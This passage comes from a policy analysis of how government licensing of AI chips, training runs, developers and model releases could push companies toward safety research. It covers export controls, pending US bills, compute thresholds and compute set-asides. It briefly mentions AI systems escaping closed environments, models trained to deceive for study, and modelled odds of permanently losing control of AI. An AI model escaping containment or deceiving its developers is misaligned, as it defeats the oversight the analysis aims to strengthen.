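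Chinese companies had other ways to obtain computing power. The bureau found that they bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and Gibson Dunn notes that they also rented compute from data centers outside China. These alternatives weaken any condition the licensor attaches to a direct sale.

On May 31, 2026, the bureau tried to close the subsidiary route by issuing guidance that sales of high-end AI chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad require a license. Companies may keep operating chips they have already bought. The think tank FDD (2026) takes the guidance as a sign that American firms had been selling such chips illegally. That is plausible, but the guidance alone doesn't show how many chips were sold or whether the sellers knew they needed a license.

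Chinese buyers may also refuse the offer. When the January rule came out, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that White House adviser David Sacks had claimed China was "rejecting" the H200. If Sacks was right, the rule's conditions had little effect on Chinese data centers.

Officials can also influence the market by removing a license requirement for a favored company. In July 2026 the bureau gave G42, an AI company controlled by the United Arab Emirates, license-free access to advanced American AI technology, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). The same outlet reported allegations that G42 had transferred technology to China, and that the head of the bureau considered its enforcement staff too small. Exempting one company can move a lot of compute and requires far fewer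 staff than checking compliance with license conditions.

### From chips to model releases

In 2026 the US government also began to influence when companies released finished models. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to submit their most advanced models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The order states that it is not intended to create mandatory licensing for developing or releasing new models.

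Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. On June 26, OpenAI previewed its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch.

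The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events together amount to licensing, although no single step does. It says every other developer could see from the controls on Anthropic what might happen if they declined a "voluntary" request. The administration reportedly completed a framework for voluntary testing in early August but did not publish it. The think tank therefore objects that officials can secretly set standards, choose early users and decide when models are released, without explicit authority from Congress.

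The OpenAI case supports part of this argument. OpenAI changed the date and audience of a major release because the government asked it to, then waited for approval before going further. But it may have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as worry about the model's hacking abilities or hope of future government contracts. One release is not enough evidence to distinguish these motives from fear of export controls. The Center for American Progress is also a prominent critic of the administration, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

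Even if the argument is right, this is licensing of releases rather than compute. Officials examine the model after the developer has already used the compute, so they can only delay its release, restrict who can use it or keep it off the market. Still, a company that expects strong hacking abilities to delay a release has a reason to limit those abilities or develop better safeguards against misuse.

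How much research would follow depends partly on whether companies know what officials will accept. The FDA's evidence standard was public, so anyone could work toward it. A secret framework can guide only the few companies that have seen it, which excludes university researchers who might otherwise design better tests for its requirements.

### Trade and security before safety research

These cases involve different products and two administrations with opposing views on AI regulation. The Biden administration used licenses mainly to keep frontier training in friendly countries and to protect models from theft. Under Trump, the Commerce Department has used them to secure supplies for American customers, raise revenue and limit access to models with dangerous hacking abilities. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls,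 defended the H200 sales, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Some of these measures could reduce risks. Guarding data centers makes it harder to steal a dangerous model, and screening remote users may prevent some misuse. But neither the diffusion rule's conditions nor the certifications for H200 exports require anyone to study how AI systems fail or to share what they learn. Cybersecurity testing before release could produce such knowledge if the testers published their methods and results.

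Export licenses might be able to include research conditions, even though they currently do not. Congress designed export controls to serve national security and foreign policy, so officials ask about military users and supply chains. The applicant is often a chip manufacturer that does not train the models, so a research condition would have to bind its customers, as the condition on model weights already does. Officials would also have to judge whether the work those customers reported was safety research, and nothing in the current rules prepares them to do so.

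The conditions attached to licenses are long, but there is only weak evidence that licenses change companies' behavior. The diffusion rule's limits never came into use. Exporters must meet the January rule's conditions to qualify for case-by-case review, but Chinese demand for the H200 is uncertain. The clearest change in a company's plans, OpenAI's limited release, followed a request that had no formal license behind it. This is mildly encouraging for a licensor hoping to steer research, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may do more than the law requires. It also means that the licensor may get its way without having to explain what it wants.

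### What the pending proposals would add

Several proposals in the United States would give public or private bodies more formal powers over advanced AI. The most detailed is the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, or Secure AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, discusses the bill alongside the executive order and a proposal from leading AI companies for a self-regulatory body. The companies would model this body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that oversees American brokers.

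| Measure | Access to models before release | Power to stop a model | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, in force | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | None under the order itself | Cybersecurity testing |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | At least 21 days, compulsory | None | Fines for withholding access, nonbinding advice, a public register |
| Industry's self-regulatory body | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules | Oversight of safety standards |
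| Center for American Progress' recommendations | Requirements to be set by Congress | Temporary, with review by the courts | Compulsory disclosure of restrictions |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Review by a new federal agency | A pause until the agency has rules and a review process | Supervised removal of dangerous capabilities |

The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one of these that would clearly act before a developer has finished a model. Its effect on research would depend on what evidence the new agency required after the initial pause. If the agency accepted only proof that a dangerous capability was gone, for example, developers would have to work on ways to remove capabilities and to check that they were not just hidden.

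Warner's bill would give the government information without a veto. Developers of the most capable models would have to give the National Security Agency the weights and the software needed to run them at least 21 days before release. The agency would test each model and offer guidance, which the developer could ignore. The developer could also release the model on schedule if the agency had not finished.

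After a seven-day warning, a developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the agency's guidance, or at least $36.5 million over a year. A large developer could afford that, but might well prefer to cooperate rather than be in open conflict with an intelligence agency.

Although the bill includes no veto, it might influence some research through its definition of a frontier model. The definition would cover any model that performs well at tasks posing serious risks to national security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, would develop the tests and revise them periodically.

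To show that its model fell outside the definition, a developer would have to investigate what other people could make the model do. This would create demand for the same research on bringing out hidden abilities that an aviation-style license would require. The board's tests could also become an industry standard, which would give the board some of the conceptual power that the FDA acquired over drug trials. But the incentive to do this research would be strongest for developers whose models were near the boundary. The developer of an obviously dangerous model would gain nothing from disputing its status, and would only have to provide access and wait.

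The power of a self-regulatory body would depend largely on whether companies had to join, because a developer that disliked a rule could leave a voluntary body. If the law required membership, the body could in effect license developers, who would also help set its standards. King & Spalding cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with industry.

The Center for American Progress recommends that Congress consider letting the president temporarily restrict a model. Its recommendations mainly concern the limits on that power. The government would have to disclose the decision, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might also be able to overturn it. These limits would make a veto more accountable, but they would not give developers any new reason to do safety research.

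Warner's package also includes a bill that steers companies more directly, though toward environmental goals. The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would generally deny AI data centers a tax deduction unless the building had a high-level green certificate or met an equivalent standard. The deduction lets owners write off a large part of the cost of certain new equipment immediately instead of over many years. King & Spalding doubts that either of Warner's bills will pass in its current form before the congressional session ends.

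Congress could offer companies that devote some of their compute to safety research the same tax advantage as green buildings. Safety research has no established certificate like the one for green buildings, so lawmakers would first have to decide who could certify it and what the certifier would need to see.

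## Choosing which compute needs a license

A licensing law has to define what needs a license before it can attach any conditions, and the definition itself steers developers. Exempt work becomes cheaper relative to licensed work, so some developers will rearrange their projects to be exempt. This helps if the exempt projects are safer, but if they are equally dangerous and only fall below a numerical threshold, the law has moved dangerous work to where the licensor can't see it.

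### Runs, data centers, chip holders and developers

Compute licensing proposals usually start with the training run. A government could instead license the data center, the company that holds the chips, or the developer as a whole.

| What needs the license | What the licensor can see | What it can influence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The size, timetable and plan of one project | Safeguards and tests for that model | Smaller experiments, and use of the model after training |
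| Data center | Total computing power and the main customers | Security, record-keeping and access for customers | The purpose of the work, and sites below the size limit |
| Chip holder | Chips owned across all sites | Location, resale and total use | Smuggled chips, and what tenants do with rented ones |
| Developer | Research spending, internal use of models and company procedures | How the company runs its whole research program | Small developers with dangerous models |

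A license for training runs lets the licensor examine a planned model closely before it exists, but it misses the many experiments that developers run outside the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most of this spending goes to other work, using data that include the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Much safety research also consists of experiments outside the final run, so a licensor that sees only final runs cannot tell whether this research is growing or shrinking.

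A data center license also covers inference, which means running a finished model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order on AI and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none of their compute thresholds accounted for inference.

Licensing chip holders makes it harder for them to avoid the requirement by dividing their chips among many small sites. The diffusion rule came close to this, since its ratios applied to all the chips an approved company owned. The approach works best if there are few holders. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep most chips in a few large data centers.

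### ControlAI's three licenses

A government can combine several of these units. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three licenses:

- A developer would need a training license for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have to submit plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system whose risk proves unacceptable.
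- A cloud company or data center would need a compute license if its hardware could perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. It would have to track its hardware and verify who its customers are.
- A developer building on a licensed model would need an application license. Approval would be automatic if the application did not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

The training threshold is based on total computation, and the data center threshold is based on speed. An Nvidia H800 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, so about 100 of them reach the data center limit. Even at full speed, they would need more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. ControlAI's compute license would therefore cover many sites that could not produce a licensable model by themselves in any reasonable time.

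This wide coverage helps against distributed training, in which developers split one run among several data centers. Barnett warns that developers could spread a dangerous run across clusters that are each too small to require monitoring. But wide coverage might also require universities and small companies to apply for licenses, although the licensor has little reason to steer most of what they do.

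The application license steers development more clearly. Someone who turns an approved model into a tool for accountants gets automatic approval, while someone who makes the model much more capable has to wait for a review. This favors applying existing capabilities over increasing them, as long as the regulator can tell the two apart.

ControlAI would also ban some capabilities in models of any size, such as the ability to escape from a closed environment. These bans limit what developers gain by staying below a threshold, but developers below it don't apply for licenses, so the regulator would have to discover their violations some other way. One ban covers AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, it could stop researchers from using one model to find and repair faults in another, and the proposal has no exemption for safety research.

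### The case for regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models. They suggest, as an example, covering companies that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plan to in the current one. They leave open what these companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants.

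Training compute has weaknesses as a measure of which models need a license. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which generates a chain of reasoning before it answers, and a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it was almost certainly trained with too little compute for the bill to cover it.

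Some dangers also do not come from any single model. A company may fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It may run hundreds of models together, each too small to need a license. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm, which rarely happens to a pill that has already left the factory.

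Regulators might instead require a license for any model with dangerous capabilities, whatever its size. The paper objects that this would give developers a reason to avoid safety research that looks for such capabilities, since finding one would bring them under regulation. A trigger based on spending avoids this problem because it applies whatever a company's researchers find.

Licensing the developer is also the most convenient option for a licensor that wants to steer. The licensor can set conditions for the company's research as a whole and doesn't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

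Companies could try to evade the trigger by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They have no similar answer for small developers, and they concede that regulating the largest companies will not be enough if models well behind the frontier become dangerous.

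Their sample definition also gives companies an incentive to reclassify some of their training work as safety research. It counts spending on activities intended to develop or train advanced models, so a company just above $1 billion could try to escape licensing this way. The licensor would then face a dispute over what counts as safety research, even before asking companies to do any.

Some laws combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. According to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP but reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The revenue threshold exempts small companies from those rules, but it might also exempt a well-funded laboratory with little revenue.

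### Lighter rules for safer kinds of AI

A licensor can also steer by treating some projects more leniently than others. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, works out such a scheme in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025). He argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine three properties:

- Autonomy is the ability to carry out tasks with many steps without much human oversight.
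- Generality is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including some that the system was not trained for.
- Intelligence here means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best.

The essay's *Appendixes* turn these properties into five tiers.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
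| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A stricter safety case and requirements such as a permanent off-switch |
| 4 | Any model above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A company planning an expert-level general system could leave out autonomy, and it would then only have to register instead of getting approval before training. It could also keep the autonomy and narrow the system to one job. The licensor doesn't have to choose between these designs, because either one removes part of the combination that Aguirre considers most dangerous.

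Liability law would reinforce the tiers. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm those systems caused, even if nobody had been negligent. A "safe harbor" would return them to ordinary liability if an approved safety case showed that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Another safe harbor would cover small systems, with a limit at least ten times lower than the caps in the top tier. To claim it, a developer would only need to supply credible compute estimates.

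These rules reward safer products rather than safety research, because a company can remove autonomy from its next model without learning anything that helps others.

Projects are also difficult to sort into tiers before training, when nobody has tested the model. Software can add autonomy later, so Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. This prevents an obvious evasion, but it also means fewer systems qualify for lenient treatment. By 2026, developers routinely connected general models to tools that let them act, and few of the most capable models could plausibly be called passive.

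Narrow systems can also be dangerous. ESM3, a biology model, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission should still be able to classify it that way, because the AI Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. A licensor that exempts narrow systems would need a similar power to apply the rules to a particular model.

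### How an exemption can attract the wrong work

An exemption attracts every project that would lose less by qualifying for it than by going through licensing. In the example of the developer with four plans, Plan B earned 80. If the evidence needed for a license costs 15, Plan B earns only 65, and the developer will switch to a narrower model that earns 70 and needs no license. If the evidence costs only 5, Plan B still earns 75 and the developer will keep it.

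But some projects can qualify for an exemption without giving anything up. If the law exempts safety research, a developer can train the model it already planned to train and describe the run as a study of how advanced models deceive people. It may even carry out the study. Reported safety research would increase, while the company's plans would stay almost the same.

Such a model can be dangerous even if its developers have honest intentions. It may be as capable as any commercial model, and researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to behave badly. Thieves could steal it like any other unreleased model, its owner could later sell access to it, and it could escape from a badly designed experiment. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster with only a few can run it afterwards. He adds that nobody yet knows how to prove that every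 copy of a model is gone. A promise to delete the model after the study would therefore offer limited protection.

Exempting experiments makes more sense than exempting large models. The international limit on training that Barnett discusses is meant to stop dangerous models from being trained at all, so people could still run existing models. Researchers could also keep studying those models and train small ones below the threshold. Much safety research would therefore never need a license.

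The licensor could offer safety projects above the threshold a faster decision or lower fees while keeping the same security and containment requirements. Developers would still have a reason to propose such work, but they would gain less from mislabeling a commercial run as a safety project, since it would have to meet the same requirements either way.

### Why a fixed threshold gets weaker

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability requires a run of 10²⁷ FLOP today, and the law requires a license above 10^26.5 FLOP, or about 3.2 × 10²⁶. If efficiency triples every year, the same capability will require:

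- 10²⁷ ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, after one year
- 10²⁷ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, after two years

After one year, the run still needs barely more compute than the licensing threshold. It drops below the threshold about two weeks later, and after two years it needs only about a third of that amount.

The result depends heavily on the rate. If efficiency merely doubled each year, the run would stay above the threshold for about 20 months. With tenfold growth it would fall below after six months. Published estimates cover an even wider range:

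- *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found improvements of roughly two to six times a year.
- Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about ten. Its authors had little data and consider this method unreliable.

Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from innovations that help large runs more than small ones. If so, small runs would take longer to reach some dangerous capabilities than a constant yearly rate implies.

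Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that efficiency triples each year and that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation. At those rates, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a capability that costs $100 million today would cost less than $7 million in two years. Far more developers could then afford it.

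A fixed threshold also covers more and more models over time. Grok 3 became the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The licensor could review many ordinary systems while missing a dangerous one that is efficient enough to stay below the threshold.

Whether a licensor should lower or raise the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If the licensor is worried about a particular capability, it has to lower the threshold as efficiency improves, which means handling more applications. Examining only the most advanced models requires raising the threshold and letting older capabilities spread without review. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives reasons for both and recommends using the threshold only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model.

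In either case, the law needs a quick way to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold without passing a new act, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold tied to one capability will be three times too high by the next yearly review.

Erosion also weakens the licensor's bargaining position. As efficiency improves, a smaller model that needs no license becomes more valuable to developers, so they will accept fewer conditions to get a license unless the licensed model gains at least as much value.

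### What to count

Developers can also shift compute to stages of training that the law does not count. In 2024 *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended counting only pretraining, the long initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text, partly because later training usually added only about 1% more compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing industry estimates that later training used 10 to 20% of the total.

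Some developers have gone much further. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model and improved them with reinforcement learning and other later training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute for reinforcement learning on its model Composer 1.5 than for pretraining. A rule that counted only pretraining would record the same amount of compute for all the OpenAI models and miss more than half of the compute used for Cursor's.

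The EU uses a broader count that includes later training and the compute used to generate artificial training data, according to *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (PPC Land). If a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, a method called distillation, the larger model's compute counts too, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

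A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A licensor that copied this rule would have to add up the compute used in successive changes. Otherwise, a company could make four changes, each using 30% of the original compute, and use more in total than the original run without exceeding the threshold.

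Experts disagree about whether to count the compute used in failed attempts. Aguirre would not count compute used to train models that were then discarded. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count it, because leaving it out lets developers hide large parts of the process. Counting it gives the licensor a fuller picture of the developer's work, but it also burdens cautious experimentation, some of which may be safety research.

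Even a perfect count of training compute leaves out the compute used for inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold could become as capable as one above it if given more compute to answer each question. Many techniques for doing this plateau, which limits the problem for now. The paper suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long thinking. Since most leading developers now train models this way, the lower threshold would probably become the main one.

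The cost of all this inference may discourage some users, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. A licensor that also licenses data centers would at least know where large amounts of inference could run. Barnett notes that if dangerous uses require large clusters, those clusters may already be monitored.

### Moving abroad

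What the license covers affects how easily a developer can avoid it by leaving. If it covers training runs or data centers within a country, the developer may only need to rent compute abroad. If it covers the developer itself, it can apply wherever the company trains, as long as the company still has offices, customers or assets in the country.

Aguirre would apply an American pause on the largest runs to companies based in the United States, companies doing business there and anyone using chips manufactured there. The business clause is the strongest, because few large developers would want to give up American customers. The chip clause would miss many of the most advanced chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, unless it also covered chips made with American technology.

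Researchers can move as well. Barnett expects any lasting limit on AI to require some restrictions on research that makes training more efficient, and warns that these would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Both he and Aguirre conclude that the strictest limits need international agreement. Neither estimates how much training would move abroad without such an agreement, although this largely determines what a national licensor can demand.

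## Making safety research a condition of the license

Once a developer needs a license, the licensor can ask for research in return. A set-aside is a license condition that obliges the developer to devote a certain share of its compute to safety research. It can support work that evidence requirements don't cover, such as studying how to control systems several generations away.

If a license requires a developer to devote a share of its resources to safety research, the licensor has to decide which resources count, how large the share should be, who does the research and whether the results become public.

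### A share of what?

The training run is the obvious base for calculating the safety research requirement, because the license covers that run. At a rate of 10%, a developer that applies to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP would have to use 10²⁶ FLOP for safety research. The licensor can calculate this amount from the application.

This condition may change nothing. Suppose the developer uses 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year for all purposes and already devotes 3% of it, or 1.5 × 10²⁶, to safety, which is more than the condition requires. A set-aside of 10% of its annual compute would require 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 3.5 × 10²⁶ more than it uses for safety now.

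Economists call the part of an activity that would not have happened without the policy "additionality". Here it equals the required amount minus what the developer would have used anyway, or zero if the developer would have used more than the requirement. The table shows additionality for the same developer, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Set-aside | Required | Already spent | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
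| 10% of one run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 20% of the same run | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% of annual compute | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10% of annual compute | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 25% of annual compute | 12.5 | 1.5 | 11 |
| One-third of research compute, if research uses 60% of annual compute | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

Nobody can observe what a developer would have spent on safety research without the condition. The licensor could instead require developers to spend more than they did the previous year, but a developer that expects this rule has a reason to spend less beforehand. The US research tax credit had a similar flaw when Congress created it in 1981. It rewarded spending above the average of the previous three years, so extra research in one year reduced a company's credit in the next three. Congress changed the formula in 1989.

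Annual compute is a broad base for a safety research requirement, and it grows with the company. It also includes the compute that serves customers, so a company with a popular chatbot would have to do far more safety research than a laboratory that only does research, even if the laboratory's models were just as dangerous. Using research compute as the base avoids this but gives companies a reason to classify research as something else.

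The research requirement could also be based on revenue. Accountants already audit revenue, and a payment in money can cover researchers' salaries as well as chips. The drawback, as with revenue thresholds, is that a laboratory with nothing to sell would owe nothing.

A broad base also makes the license more expensive because it covers everything the developer does with its chips, as the diffusion rule's ratios do. In the example with four plans, the developer would give up on the license if the set-aside and the required evidence together cost more than 20.

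### Proposed rates and current spending

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which it considered comparable to their spending on making AI more capable. It noted that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. The proposed work ranges from studying how models work internally to reducing bias and defending society against misuse. The proposal is an appeal to funders, not a license condition, although the same paper says governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems.

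The most detailed set-aside proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It would require companies to use at least 25% of all their compute for safety research that they publish. The government would start at around 5%, low enough that little harm would result if companies used all of it for capabilities instead, and raise the rate once the rules worked. The group recommends piloting rates of 5 to 20% now.

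Another proposal would reserve a fixed fraction of each large run's compute for government inspectors to test the model at several points during training. Tying the set-aside to the size of the run makes sense here, since a larger run probably needs more testing. But the inspectors would learn mostly about the model they tested.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026), from the think tank IFP, suggests that once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, the government should give companies incentives to move compute and staff out of it. They could move them either to research on safety and society's resilience or to serving customers and building applications. The paper doesn't specify a rate. Given that choice, a company would probably serve customers because they bring in revenue.

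Until recently, outsiders could only guess how these rates compared with the share of compute developers already devote to safety research. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, but the promise did not show how much compute that research actually received. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it had classified work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

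News reports disagree about what another figure, 12%, measures. According to Soni, it is safety's share of the research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* takes it to be the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven work, whether or not that work concerned safety. A licensor that relied on such disclosures would need to set the definitions.

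The 6% is also a share of research compute, while the AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of total compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic spent roughly 60% of its compute budget on research and development in 2025. If that share still holds, 6% of research compute is about 3.6% of the total, and a 25% set-aside would require nearly seven times as much.

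The gap between 3.6% and 25% amounts to billions of dollars a year. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, 3.6% is about $1.4 billion and 25% is about $10 billion. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so 25% would be $12.5 billion.

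Spending at Anthropic is growing about fourfold a year. If a license required a fixed amount of safety compute, that amount would shrink by three-quarters relative to spending within a year at that pace, so requiring a percentage is safer.

### Who does the research

The simplest arrangement is for the licensee to do the research itself. Its staff know the models and can apply discoveries quickly, and the secret weights don't have to leave the company. But a company will favor research that helps its own products, and it has little reason to look hard for faults that would embarrass it or delay a release.

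Outside researchers are more likely to look for such faults, but they need access to the models to find them. Every group that holds a copy of the weights is another target for thieves, so the licensee would probably have to run the experiments on its own machines under the outsiders' direction.

The AI Futures Project would let companies donate the compute to nonprofit safety groups instead. The extra 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example would require about 28,000 chips as fast as the H100, running all year at 40% of their peak speed. Few nonprofits have the engineers to use even a small part of that compute.

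Alternatively, all licensees could contribute compute or money to a pooled fund, and a board would choose the projects. This could prevent several companies from repeating the same experiment. It could also support work that no company would fund alone because its competitors would benefit equally. The board would need to recognize promising research in advance, and the difficulty of doing so is also what makes allocation imprecise. It would also need the licensees to lend their best models, since compute alone is of limited use for studying how frontier models fail.

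A licensor could combine these arrangements, for example by letting the licensee keep half of the set-aside and sending the rest outside.

### Whether the results must be public

Safety research that stays inside one company protects only that company's models. Publication lets competitors, universities and regulators use the results and check them.

The AI Futures Project also sees publication as a way to deal with the difficulty of telling safety research from other work. Under a publication rule, a company that used its set-aside to make models more capable would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to do this even if nobody could define safety research exactly.

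If companies had to publish all their code, they might run safety experiments on outdated systems to avoid revealing how their current ones work, which could make the research worse. The proposal therefore requires them to publish all results and most code, with exceptions for code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions, and the auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities was still published.

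If a safety team happens to discover a cheaper way to train models, the publication rule requires the company to share it with everyone, including developers who have no license and those in countries without licensing. The rule removes much of the company's incentive to look for such methods, but it still spreads any that researchers find by accident. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to make a model reveal how to produce a weapon. A licensor could let researchers share those privately with other licensees and government testers.

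### Where the compute would come from

A set-aside determines how much compute goes to safety but not what the developer gives up to provide it. The developer could run fewer capability experiments or serve fewer customers, and these choices affect risk differently.

Gan compares them in a mathematical model of a single developer during an 18-month period of very rapid progress. The period starts when AI has fully automated coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At first the developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. If nothing changes, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75%, a figure Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project.

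In this model, raising the safety share from 5% to about 15% by cutting service to customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. With the same loss of service, the chance falls to 51% if the developer does most of the research early, because knowledge gained at the start protects everything that follows. If the chance starts at 25% instead, early research lowers it to 14%.

These percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't evidence that a real set-aside would work so well. The comparison between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research is more useful. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability arrives, but it also delays better models for customers. With Gan's baseline numbers and a modest sacrifice of services, taking compute from customers sacrifices less overall, provided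 they could quickly use the compute that becomes free when the period ends. Taking it from capability research sacrifices less if that research uses more than 64% of all compute.

Research may already account for more than 64% of Anthropic's compute spending. Its financial statements imply that paying customers accounted for at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more also includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

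The AI Futures Project's proposal would leave at most 5% of compute for making models more capable, because it combines the 25% for safety research with a minimum of 70% for outside customers. The group assumes that spillover from the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, doubling the effective amount. Even so, the proposal would drastically slow capability progress as well as support safety research. A licensor that wants the research without the slowdown would require a smaller share for safety and drop the customer minimum.

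The two proposals also differ on timing. In Gan's best schedule, the developer starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and cuts the share step by step. The AI Futures Project starts with a low share because the rules on publication and auditing need testing, whereas Gan assumes that regulators can already monitor how a developer uses its chips and enforce the rules. Both could be right if the pilots come before the most dangerous period. A government that waited for that period to begin its pilots would still be requiring only a low share when early research was most valuable.

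### Research clauses in oil licenses

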